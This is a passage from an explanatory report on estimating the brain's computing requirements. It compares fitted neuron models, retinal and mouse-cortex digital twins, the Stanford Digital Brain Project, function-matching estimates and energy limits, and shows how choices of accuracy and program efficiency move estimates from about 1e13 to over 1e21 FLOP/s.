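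In a related test, Spieler and colleagues trained their artificial neuron to report the sum of two spoken digits, encoded as spikes. A single ELM neuron learned to do this and outperformed an LSTM with five times as many parameters. But it had 186,000 parameters, far more than it had needed to imitate the pyramidal cell, and the team trained it with a method they don't consider biologically plausible. They warn against drawing direct conclusions about what real neurons can learn.

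*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) tested how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between adding more ELM neurons to a network and making each neuron more complicated. On a task of predicting the next character in Wikipedia text, a balance between the two worked best. When the parameter budget was quadrupled, the best configuration went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. A similar balance worked best with a fixed number of FLOP instead of parameters.

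This counts against the idea that a real neuron's complexity must be a biological accident with no use in computation. But it doesn't justify multiplying a large estimate of computing power per neuron by 100 billion neurons. If more neurons can partly substitute for more complex ones, and vice versa, a machine built to perform the brain's tasks could use a different mix of the two.

The objection about hurricanes matters less if the aim is to emulate the brain rather than to perform its tasks. An emulation has to predict what each cell does, whether or not that behaviour is useful, just as a weather model has to predict the storm. The size of the fitted network is then relevant, provided that the simulation it was fitted to is accurate and the emulation needs such precise predictions.

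### How the accuracy target changes the answer

The 0.991 threshold that Spieler and colleagues used was simply the approximate score the seven-layer network had reached. Beniaguev and colleagues also trained their network to match the voltage at the cell body as well as the spikes, although other neurons mostly respond to the spikes. Carlsmith guesses that in many but not all parts of the brain, a neuron's firing rate is enough and the exact timing of its spikes doesn't matter.

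The two smallest models in the table show how much less computation a lower standard of accuracy would require. The seven-layer network had a typical voltage error of 0.71 millivolts and explained 94.6% of the variance. If Spieler and colleagues measured errors in the same way, their smaller Branch-ELM explained about 95%, the simplest ELM about 73%, and the integrate-and-fire model about 44%. The simplest ELM has roughly a quarter as many parameters as the smaller Branch-ELM, but nearly all of its parameters are synaptic weights. It has only eight others, while the smaller Branch-ELM has 2,404. If the program used synaptic weights only when spikes arrived, going from 73% to 95% would take about 300 times as much computation, raising the total for the brain from about 1.6e15 to 5e17 FLOP/s, not counting synaptic events.

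Simple models have scored over 90% for other cells and other measures of success. In 2018 Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of a simulated pyramidal cell from the upper layers of the cortex, using inputs meant to resemble those in a living brain. A model that added up the inputs and applied one non-linearity to the total was more than 90% accurate.

Poirazi and colleagues' two-layer network of 2003 explained 94% of the variation in a simulated cell's output, but this figure isn't comparable with the seven-layer network's 94.6%. As *Dendrites and Efficiency* points out, the earlier networks predicted firing rates averaged over time, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues predicted the cell's behaviour in each millisecond. A model can predict the average rate correctly and still mistime most of the spikes.

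Experiments on real cells make the comparison harder still. Naud and Gerstner reviewed simple models of how neurons in a dish respond to a fluctuating current. The models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, and 60% to 100% in fast-spiking inhibitory cells. In 2014, Naud and colleagues injected current into a dendrite as well as the cell body, and a two-compartment model scored 72% on a similar scale, close to the best results for the cell body alone. Models of this kind typically need thousands or tens of thousands of FLOP/s, roughly a million times less than the seven-layer network. But injecting current does not test how a cell combines inputs from thousands of synapses.

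These percentages refer to the predictable spikes because a real neuron doesn't respond in exactly the same way each time it receives the same input. Researchers could stop improving a model once its errors are no larger than this variation, by the same reasoning that Sandberg and Bostrom applied to the brain's noise. Some of the variation could still matter to the brain, though, if it reflects inputs that the experimenter didn't measure. A simulation like Hay's always gives the same output for the same input, so there is no similar limit on how closely researchers can try to match it by enlarging the network.

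## Fitting models to recordings from the retina and from large populations of neurons

The retina is the easiest living tissue in which to measure inputs, outputs and the noise that limits any model's accuracy. Its input is light, which the experimenter controls. Its output is the spikes of its ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve, and electrodes can record these spikes directly. A model fitted to such data covers all the processing between light and spikes, so fitting it doesn't require measuring what each synapse receives. The need for that measurement was the main obstacle to fitting a model to a single living neuron.

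The black-box approach can also account for signals that a count of spikes would miss. Carlsmith notes that some neurons in early sensory systems release neurotransmitter continually, in amounts that depend on their voltage, without spiking. He also cites a 2013 study by Trenholm and colleagues, which found that a network of mouse retinal cells connected by gap junctions registers the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever the object's speed. A mechanistic estimate would need a separate item for each of these processes. A fitted model can capture their effects from the recordings, but only if the recordings include stimuli that trigger them, such as moving objects.

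### Predicting the retina's output

In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues fitted a three-layer convolutional network to the responses of ganglion cells to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at above 0.7. The cells' reliability, meaning how well their responses matched when a stimulus was repeated, was 0.8. In 2017 Batty and colleagues had used a two-layer recurrent network, which retains information about past input, and shared most of its units between cells. It captured about 80% of the explainable variance, the part of a cell's response that repeats when the stimulus repeats.

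These scores are closer than they look. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance a prediction explains, so 0.7 corresponds to 49% and 0.8 to 64%. If the reliability of 0.8 is the right ceiling for the first network, that network explained about three-quarters of the variance any model could have explained. That is a good result for living tissue, though the network still missed about a quarter of the repeatable response.

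Much simpler models can sometimes do nearly as well. Linear-nonlinear models, the simplest of the cascade models described earlier, predict many ganglion cells well when the stimulus is random flicker, but they do worse on natural scenes. In 2016 McIntosh and colleagues found that convolutional networks were markedly more accurate than linear-nonlinear models on natural scenes and generalized better from one kind of stimulus to another. Someone who had tested only with flicker would have concluded that a linear-nonlinear model was enough.

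### From a ganglion cell to a brain

Carlsmith describes some of the networks fitted to retinal cells as needing a great many FLOP/s. Suppose, for example, that a network receives a patch of 50 × 50 pixels from each of the last 40 frames of video. Its first layer has eight filters, each covering 15 × 15 pixels and all 40 frames, and applies each filter at 36 × 36 positions. This takes about 93 million multiply-adds (36 × 36 × 8 × 15 × 15 × 40) for every new frame. A smaller second layer might add 5 million. At two FLOP per multiply-add and 100 frames a second, the network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s.

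The computing power needed per cell depends on how many cells share the network. Once the program has computed the two layers, predicting one more ganglion cell's response in the same patch takes only a weighted sum of the second layer's output, about a million FLOP/s. The model therefore needs 2e10 FLOP/s per cell if the experimenter recorded a single cell, but about 2e8 if she recorded a hundred, even though the cells and the network are the same.

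The table compares these figures with two linear-nonlinear models of the same patch. The first stores a separate weight for every pixel in every frame. The second uses one spatial pattern and one time course, so it can reuse earlier results and process only the newest frame. The totals assume a million ganglion cells per retina and use the factor of 100,000 by which Moravec scaled his own retina estimate up to the brain.

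| Model (illustrative sizes) | FLOP/s per ganglion cell | FLOP/s for the retina | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear, one pattern and one time course | 5e5 | 5e11 | 5e16 |
| Linear-nonlinear, full set of weights | 2e7 | 2e13 | 2e18 |
| Convolutional network shared by 100 cells | 2e8 | 2e14 | 2e19 |
| Separate convolutional network for each cell | 2e10 | 2e16 | 2e21 |

The brain totals differ by a factor of 40,000, mostly because of how the program organises its arithmetic. The convolutional network in this example reprocesses old input at every step, as does the seven-layer network fitted to a pyramidal cell, which a recurrent network avoids doing.

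Carlsmith accepts that estimates based on recent retinal networks are higher than his mechanistic range, but he treats them as very weak evidence, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. Larson raised a related worry that simple models may have succeeded where they did because those cases were easy. Carlsmith suggests a less troubling explanation, that researchers have done best at the edges of the nervous system because they can identify and control the inputs and outputs there. If he is right, success in the retina reflects ease of measurement more than how much computation a cell does, and the same method should be harder to apply deeper in the brain.

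### Digital twins of the mouse visual cortex

A cell in the cortex receives most of its input from neurons that nobody is recording. Researchers therefore fit a model that predicts the recorded activity of thousands of an animal's neurons from what the animal sees and does. A digital twin is a model of this kind, fitted to one animal, that can predict the animal's neural responses to new stimuli.

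The usual recording method is calcium imaging. When a neuron spikes, calcium enters it and makes a fluorescent marker glow more brightly, so a microscope can follow thousands of cells at once. In most of the models, a shared core turns the video into visual features, and a small readout for each neuron combines those features into a predicted response.

Wang and colleagues published a prominent model of this kind in *Nature* in April 2025. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), earlier models of the visual cortex could predict responses only to the types of stimuli in their training data, while this one could predict responses to a wide range of new ones. It could also predict anatomical features of each neuron, which suggests that the numbers it had learned for each cell reflected more than the films the mice had watched.

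*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, is the largest study of how such models improve with scale. It uses recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice over 323 sessions. The mice ran on a wheel while watching films, photographs and artificial patterns, and microscopes measured each neuron 6 to 14 times a second. The team trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict one second of activity in 3,072 neurons at a time. The models received the neurons' activity in the previous second, the current activity of some other neurons, the video, or a combination of these.

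The table gives the correlation between prediction and recording for models trained on all 323 sessions. The last column is for the reverse task, predicting the animal's pupil position, pupil size and running speed from its neural activity.

| Parameters | Past activity only | Past activity and video | 256 other neurons | 256 other neurons and video | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
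| 5 million | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 20 million | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 80 million | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 300 million | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

A correlation of 0.37 isn't comparable with the retinal networks' scores. It accounts for only about 14% of the variance, far less than those networks did, but Willeke and colleagues scored every prediction against a single showing of the stimulus and didn't correct for noise, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. They chose this measure to compare all the tasks fairly, but it doesn't show how much of the predictable activity their models missed. Their models beat the specialised models they were tested against on nearly every task, including when both had the same training data.

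Researchers can record the zebrafish brain much more completely than the mouse brain. ZAPBench, the 2025 benchmark described earlier, covers close to the whole brain of a larval fish, so it misses far fewer of each neuron's inputs. But the microscope needs about a second for each complete picture. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the first benchmarks designed to provide both past activity and a connectome as inputs, and teams have already imaged several larval zebrafish brains finely enough to see synapses. If adding the wiring greatly improves the forecasts, that would suggest that activity alone had not given the model enough information about the circuit.

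### More data or a bigger model

The mouse models gained much more from extra data than from extra parameters. A 5-million-parameter model trained on eight sessions scored 0.25 when it predicted activity from past activity and video. Training on all 323 sessions, about forty times as many, raised the score to 0.32. Increasing the model's size sixtyfold, to 300 million parameters, then added only another 0.02. The gains were minimal beyond 80 million parameters, and on some tasks the models began to overfit, learning chance patterns in the training data that were absent from the test data.

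Willeke and colleagues conclude that a lack of data limited their models of the mouse's visual cortex, so their results don't show that about 80 million parameters are enough. In their experiments, a larger model needed a minimum amount of data before it overtook a smaller one, and its lead then grew as they added more. A bigger dataset would therefore probably justify a bigger model. Anyone who used the model's size to estimate the brain's computing requirement would then get a larger number without having learned anything new about how much computation the brain does. This work is part of an effort that already trains transformers with about a billion parameters, according to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*.

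Prediction stops improving in some studies of other brain data but not in others. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) found that vision models kept getting better at matching behaviour as they grew, while their match to neural activity levelled off. Antonello and colleagues (2023) saw no levelling off when they predicted fMRI responses to speech. Ye and colleagues used electrode recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys and people, and found that differences between datasets limited the gains and that more training on pooled data could not fully remove the problem. How a model's score rises with size seems to depend on the kind of recording, which is a reason not to rely on any single curve.

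Willeke and colleagues speculate that richer data could suddenly make brain models much more capable, as they say small improvements did for language models, but their own results show steady, modest gains. They also report that 60,000 neurons from eight mice were enough for strong predictions, probably because many neurons carry overlapping information. This fits Meister's view that the brain uses many cells to represent each variable.

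### Running compute and fitting compute

The size of the 80-million-parameter mouse model gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to run it. A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens and applies most of its weights to each one. If the middle layers handled 1,000 tokens per second of activity (a round number for illustration), and the model used every weight for one multiplication and one addition per token, it would perform 8e7 × 2 × 1,000 = 1.6e11 FLOP/s. This is about 5e7 FLOP/s for each of the 3,072 neurons. At the same rate per neuron, 100 billion neurons would need about 5e18 FLOP/s.

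The estimate depends on each of these choices. With 100 tokens, it would be a tenth as large. If the shared layers could serve ten times as many neurons, their compute per neuron would also fall to a tenth, or 5e6 FLOP/s, as in the retinal example. The compute specific to each neuron would stay the same.

That specific part also takes up memory, because the mouse model stores 128 learned numbers to identify each neuron, or about 290 million for the whole dataset. The sizes in the table must exclude these numbers, since the smallest model has only a million parameters. Willeke and colleagues list this growth with the number of neurons as a limitation, because it makes training expensive. At 128 numbers per neuron, 100 billion neurons would need about 1.3e13 numbers, or 26 terabytes at two bytes each.

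With present data, the neurons in a model almost have to share a core. The 150 billion measurements in the mouse dataset come to about 65,000 per neuron, or between one and three hours of recording. If each neuron had its own copy of the seven-layer network, which has 9.2 million weights, researchers would have to fit about 140 weights for each measurement. They can fit a network that large to one simulated cell because a simulation can produce as many examples as they need.

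The compute needed to fit a model depends on how many examples it processes during training. Each example takes two to three times as much computation as running the model once, because gradient descent also needs a backward pass. Willeke and colleagues trained for at least 250,000 steps. If each step used 32 examples, again for illustration, the model processed 8 million one-second examples. Fitting it then took as much computation as running it for 16 to 24 million seconds, or about six to nine months. This comparison doesn't depend on the number of tokens, which changes the compute for fitting and running by the same factor. With 1,000 tokens, fitting would take 2.6e18 to 3.8e18 FLOP.

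This is the compute for one successful run. To draw their curves, the team trained models of five sizes and on five amounts of data, and also trained many saved versions for another 10,000 steps each. Anyone who doesn't know in advance which model will work also needs compute for the models that fail.

Fitting a model to a new animal can take much less compute. On data from the SENSORIUM 2023 competition, in which teams predicted the responses of mouse neurons to video, the researchers kept the shared network fixed and fitted only the parameters specific to each neuron. This model still beat the previous best one. Fitting a second brain may therefore take far less compute than fitting the first, provided the two process information in much the same way.

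Fitting a model that runs at the human total of 5e18 FLOP/s to the same 8 million examples would take 8e25 to 1.2e26 FLOP. This is a low guess, because a model that large would almost certainly need more examples than a model of a few thousand neurons. The more serious difficulty is that nobody has the recordings to fit it to.

### Slow signals and missing inputs

Calcium rises and falls much more slowly than a neuron's voltage. Measurements taken 6 to 14 times a second are 70 to 170 milliseconds apart, while a spike lasts about one millisecond. A program can estimate how much a cell fired in each interval, but two bursts with quite different timing can leave almost the same calcium trace. Willeke and colleagues upsampled their recordings to 30 values a second to match the competition's format, which added no information. They then had to leave a short gap between the past activity and the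 activity to be predicted so that the upsampling wouldn't make the prediction artificially easy.

The mouse model's 5e7 FLOP/s per neuron and the seven-layer network's 2e10 are therefore figures for different tasks, since only the seven-layer network predicted a cell's activity millisecond by millisecond. The mouse model leaves out the difficult part if an emulation needs exact timing, but if firing rates are enough, most of the seven-layer network's computation may have gone into unnecessary detail.

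Faster recording methods cover fewer neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrodes can record several thousand neurons at once, voltage imaging, which can detect single spikes, can record tens of thousands, and calcium imaging has recorded about a million in the mouse cortex. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Unrecorded inputs cause a different problem, because their effects look like noise. We can write a neuron's response as R = f(S) + g(H) + e. Here S is the stimulus, e is true randomness, and H is everything else that affects the cell, which might include the animal's alertness, its movements or signals from parts of the brain outside the microscope's view. When the experimenter repeats the stimulus, f(S) stays the same while g(H) changes, so the usual measure of explainable variance counts g(H) as noise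 even if it follows exact rules.

The mouse results show how much explainable activity can be mistaken for noise. With past activity as its only input, the 80-million-parameter model scored 0.25, and adding the video raised this to 0.34. If the team had not known what was on the screen, they could not have distinguished the activity explained by the video from randomness. Knowing what other neurons are doing also explains some activity that would otherwise look random. A model can therefore reach the ceiling set by repeated stimuli and still miss much of what determines a cell's activity. That may be acceptable for a model of vision, but an emulation must also produce g(H), because in a working brain those signals come from other cells that the emulation has to represent too.

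### When several models fit the same recordings

In the table of mouse results, increasing model size from 1 million to 80 million parameters raised the score from 0.31 to 0.34 when the models had both past activity and video. The 300-million-parameter model did no better than the 80-million one. Models that differ 300-fold in size thus fit the recordings almost equally well. The recordings therefore provide little evidence about which size is right, and a researcher's choice of target score can change the estimated computing requirement by a factor of a hundred or more.

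The same uncertainty applies to the model's internal workings. Suppose neurons A and B usually fire together. A might drive B, B might drive A, or an unrecorded third cell might drive both. All three explanations can predict the recordings, but they predict different effects on B if someone silences A. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and want experimenters to switch chosen neurons on and off as well. Mechanistic models have this problem too, as the simulations of the crab and lobster stomach circuit showed.

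If someone only wants a program that performs the circuit's task, the best of several equivalent models would be the one that needs the least computing power. But the size of a black-box model is little help in estimating the computing power needed for a brain emulation, because a model with the wrong causes can be larger or smaller than the right one.

Models that score equally on familiar stimuli can also score differently on unfamiliar ones. The SENSORIUM 2023 competition had a main test on natural video and a second on kinds of stimuli absent from the training data. The winning entry scored 0.29 on the first and 0.22 on the second. The later mouse model scored 0.33 and 0.30, a much smaller drop. But the full dataset behind that model included drifting patterns, moving dots and noise, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar stimuli. The test can't separate this effect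 from any improvement in capturing how the visual cortex works.

None of the mice in these experiments was learning a task, and Willeke and colleagues caution that the method might not transfer to behaviour more complex than the spontaneous running and eye movements they recorded. Their model also cannot change with experience. It uses a learned label for each recording session to adjust for differences between days, but it treats those differences as fixed and has no rule for how one day's experience alters the next day's responses.

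### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Several groups are now trying the same approach on people. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a model that the company says can predict the brain's response to almost any sight or sound. Meta calls it a digital twin of human neural activity. On 2 November 2026, Stanford announced a larger effort to collect new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, and Stanford would not disclose the amount.

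The project will combine two kinds of scanner. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen and flow. At Stanford's field strength it can locate activity to about a millimetre, but blood flow responds slowly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors in a helmet to detect the tiny magnetic fields of active neurons. It follows activity from one millisecond to the next but is poor at locating it in the brain. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the first of ten planned experiments, in which people will watch and listen to natural scenes, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. They will do this in one scanner and then the other, so the model will have to combine responses from separate occasions.

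The team plans to measure how accuracy grows with scale and to test the model on conditions left out of training, on other groups' data and against simpler models. This would answer some of the doubts about generalisation. When Chan (2026) described the project in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, it was still waiting for approval from the university's ethics board and recruitment had not begun.

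Its boldest idea is what the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute calls the super-resolution hypothesis. It holds that a model that has to match both scanners' recordings and the person's behaviour might reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can record, rivalling electrodes inside the skull. There is some logic to this, since each scanner rules out patterns of activity that the other would allow. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, and a huge number of firing patterns would give the same readings. Something other than the readings would have to determine which pattern the model predicts, and only recordings from inside the brain could show whether the prediction was correct.

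The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a wider debate in *The Journal of Neuroscience* between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether predicting the brain explains it, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body. The debate has practical consequences for the Stanford team. The psychologist and computer scientist Daniel Yamins told Chan that the team wants to find out where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. To do that, the team must predict the effects of interventions, and models fitted only to passive recordings are least reliable for such predictions.

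Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue in a review that the quality of measurements, more than computing power, limits how faithful a copy of a human brain can be. The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* summarises their view that a true digital twin must represent one living person and keep changing as new measurements of that person arrive. Stanford's plan to train a single model across about 100 people falls well short of that. Zhang and colleagues expect digital twins of human brains to combine detailed maps of small regions, statistics for larger ones and whole-brain scans.

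A model fitted to scans will also give a misleading estimate of computing power if someone divides its operations among the brain's parts. With one output per cubic millimetre, it would predict a little over a million values at a time instead of the activity of 100 billion neurons. At the same number of FLOP/s per output, the scanner's resolution would lower the estimate for the whole brain by a factor of nearly 100,000. Zanichelli and colleagues give non-invasive methods little space for a similar reason. These methods can't resolve single neurons or single spikes, so they don't supply the detail that an emulation needs.

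## Why the estimates differ, and how to weigh them

Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain range from about 1e13 to above 1e21 FLOP/s, but few of them measure the same thing. The table lists the main ones, roughly in order of size. Two were made without modelling neurons. Moravec scaled up a program that does the retina's job, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* starts from the number of messages that neurons send each other. The last row is Carlsmith's very loose guess at the computing power needed to run Hay and colleagues' detailed simulation for every neuron in the brain. That simulation also supplied the data for the seven-layer network.

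| Estimate | Target | Level of detail | Time step | Accuracy demanded | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, mechanistic | The brain's tasks | Spikes, synapses, simple neurons | Per spike for synapses, 0.1 to 10 ms for neurons | Enough to do the tasks (untested) | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Moravec, retina scaled up | The brain's tasks | Edge and motion detection | 100 ms | Similar detections | 1e14 |
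| AI Impacts, communication | Messages between neurons | Spikes and synapses | Per spike | None | 1e16 to 3e17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | Emulation | Neurons and their spikes | 1 ms | Errors below the brain's own noise (untested) | 1e18 |
| Spieler and colleagues, smaller Branch-ELM | Output of a simulated cell | Fitted network | 1 ms | AUC of 0.991 | 1e18 |
| Willeke and colleagues, scaled up | Recorded activity of mouse neurons | Fitted network shared by 3,072 neurons | 33 ms | None set (best correlation 0.37) | 5e18 |
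| Beniaguev and colleagues, seven-layer network | Output of a simulated cell | Fitted network | 1 ms | AUC of 0.991 | 2e21 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | Emulation | Ion channels in 10,000 compartments per neuron | 0.1 ms | Errors below the brain's own noise (untested) | 1e22 |
| Carlsmith's guess for Hay's simulation | Emulation of each cell | Ion channels and dendrites | Not stated | Not applicable | 1e24 |

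### From 1e15 to 2e21

Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s is close to what Izhikevich's neuron model needs to simulate 1e11 neurons at 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond. The estimate of 2e21 uses the same number of neurons and the same time step, so the whole gap comes from raising the operations per neuron per millisecond from 13 to about 18 million. Three changes to the larger estimate remove almost all of the difference.

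| Change | FLOP/s for the brain | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the seven-layer network | 1.8e21 | |
| Switch to the smallest network known to fit as well | 1.1e18 | 1,700 |
| Use synaptic weights only when a spike arrives | 4.8e17 | 2.2 |
| Accept a model that explains 73% of the voltage variance, not 95% | 1.6e15 | 300 |

(Synaptic events, which the last two rows leave out, would add 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s at one FLOP each.)

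Switching networks accounts for about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. This change, like skipping synapses that receive no spike, affects only the program's efficiency and has nothing to do with the brain.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the standard of accuracy, which depends on both the goal and how the brain works. Someone who wants to emulate each cell has a reason to demand 95% accuracy, whether or not the brain uses the extra detail. If the goal is only to perform the brain's tasks, neuroscientists need to establish whether those tasks depend on the behaviour that a model using less computing power gets wrong.

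The answer depends partly on how precisely spikes must be timed. Barn owls, for example, locate sounds using spike timing precise to about a millisecond or better. But a brain that depended on such precision everywhere would be fragile. In 2007 Izhikevich and Edelman changed one spike among millions in a simulated network, and within half a second the network's firing pattern was completely different. Real brains keep working despite their noise, which suggests that the exact pattern often doesn't matter. We don't know whether the 73% model is good enough, because nobody has built a brain-sized network of such models and tested what it can do.

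The table of changes omits two further disagreements about the brain: whether Hay's simulation faithfully copies a living cell, and whether neurons outside the cortex are as complicated as a large pyramidal cell.

### How each approach goes wrong

A mechanistic estimate is too low if it leaves out a process, and too high if it counts parts separately when they work together on one useful operation, as the transistors in a graphics chip do.

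More recordings alone may not show which error someone has made. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but didn't meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. Removing details from a working model, as Sandberg and Bostrom recommend, would be a more useful test.

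For a fixed set of data and a fixed target score, a black-box estimate is an upper bound, and a better search for small networks can only lower it. The estimate may still be too low for the brain itself if a neuron does something complicated only under conditions that the experimenter never produced, or if the recording is too slow or noisy to show it. Testing the model on new kinds of input, and on what happens when someone switches neurons on or off, would reveal some of these failures.

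Function matching requires knowing what a brain region does and how much of the brain's work it does. The estimate is too low if the artificial system does only part of the region's job, and too high if the system is inefficient. Neuroscientists can correct the first error by finding tasks that the region still does better than the system, and engineers can correct the second by building a smaller system that performs equally well.

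### The case for detail and the case for simplicity

De Schutter, who argues for detailed models, told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity rather than by simplifying, and that there are good reasons for the complexity it has produced. In his view, many common simplifications have no solid scientific foundation and are closer to "the way we do things". He wants neuroscientists to find out what the underlying mechanisms do, and thinks this may eventually show which ones a model can simplify.

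Larson, of the OpenWorm project, also favours caution. Detailed worm models have failed so far, but they may have the right processes and the wrong values, so their failure doesn't refute him. Druckmann says that a neuron can have a few dozen of some 200 to 300 types of ion channel, and that tools for measuring the properties detailed models need have barely improved in 20 years.

Zador, by contrast, believes that integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. Deep learning gives his view some support. Its artificial neurons are very simple, and engineers can often replace one non-linearity with another. Networks of these units perform very complex tasks, whereas more biologically detailed units have had no comparable practical success. Christiano adds that it is hard to name any computation that benefits from a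 property Hodgkin-Huxley neurons have and simpler units lack.

Evolution can also support the case that individual neurons do simple computations. Two of Carlsmith's experts suggested that the earliest neurons probably did something very basic, such as triggering movement in response to a stimulus. Evolution would then have recombined these simple parts rather than adding elaborate computation inside each one. Human neurons don't look very different from those of much simpler animals, which fits this account.

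Amodei's signalling argument is more general, and Carlsmith took from it his rule that only the signals between cells matter. Some experts go further and argue that the signals carry too little information for the computation between input and output to be very complicated. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses, and each receives one spike a second in one of 1,000 possible time slots. Each spike then carries about 10 bits, so the neuron receives about 10,000 bits a second. A neuron with 10,000 synapses would receive about 100,000 bits a second and might send out only about 10. Meister makes a similar point about whole people, whose movements convey perhaps 10 to 40 bits a second.

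But a signal with few bits doesn't always take little computation to process. RSA-240, a number used as a code-breaking challenge, is about 800 bits long, yet finding its prime factors took the equivalent of roughly 900 years on a single processor core. Carlsmith doubts that neurons factor large numbers and thinks there may be a good argument from limited signals to limited computation, but nobody has yet shown him how to derive a limit on FLOP/s that way. Amodei's argument is therefore a strong reason to leave things out of a model, but it gives little support to any particular FLOP/s estimate.

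The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a neuroscientist choosing a model to learn from has different needs from someone estimating how much computation is enough. De Schutter could be right that researchers will need detailed models to discover what they can leave out, and Zador could be right that the finished model will be simple. The detail would then make the research more expensive without increasing the computing power needed to run the finished model.

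Counting the experts on each side doesn't help much. Carlsmith did not choose a representative sample, and he thinks the way he found his experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. Many of the experts said that views on this subject, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, the tradition someone trained in, or wanting their own research to be important.

### Scaling up from a region's job

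Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each signalling edges or motion in one patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1e6 × 10 × 100 = 1e9 instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec multiplies by 100,000 and gets 1e14 instructions a second.

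Moravec's choice to scale from the retina to the brain by volume matters a great deal. He says that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by the number of neurons would give only 1e12 instructions a second. His method allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron in the brain but only ten for each one in the retina. He concedes that 1,000 is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he has in mind efficient programs that imitate about a thousand neurons at once.

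Moravec also offers a check based on memory. At one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses hold 1e14 bytes, which fits the ratio long typical of computers, about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. But that ratio came from what customers found convenient, and it no longer holds. El Capitan performs over 300 FLOP/s per byte of memory.

Other estimates of this type are similar. Kurzweil got 1e15 from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10,000 calculations a second for each neuron. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler compared networks that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text with the brain areas that do similar work. He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s would equal or exceed the brain's capacity.

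The visual cortex provides a rough example of such a comparison. ResNet-152 needs 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture, so classifying ten pictures a second would take 1e11 FLOP/s. If recognising objects uses 1% of the brain, the whole brain needs 1e13 FLOP/s. If it uses 0.1%, the total is 1e14 FLOP/s. If classifying pictures is also only a tenth of what that 0.1% does, the total rises to 1e15 FLOP/s.

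Carlsmith gives function matching less weight than the mechanistic method, partly because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does or how many FLOP/s would fully replicate it. The retina's function is better understood, but the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. He treats the visual-cortex comparisons as weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

They are more of a problem for the largest estimates. At 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron, classifying ten pictures a second would take no more computing power than five neurons. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, made a similar objection to figures around 1e22. He noted that graphics processors could already transcribe speech tolerably well, which is surely more than a hundred-billionth of what a brain does. Someone who thinks the brain's tasks require 2e21 FLOP/s must explain why artificial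 networks can do recognisable parts of its work with so little. The objection is weaker for an emulation, which must reproduce what each neuron does even if the brain uses its neurons wastefully.

### What the brain's energy use rules out

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 K, this comes to 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits a second.

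Sandberg gives a limit of 1.6e22, more than twice as high. He uses 1.3e-21 joules per bit, which would be correct at about 136 K (−137 °C). Carlsmith also cites a 2013 estimate by De Castro of 1e23 operations a second for the parts of the brain that make quick, automatic inferences. At body temperature, erasing that many bits each second would take about 300 watts, fifteen times what the whole brain uses.

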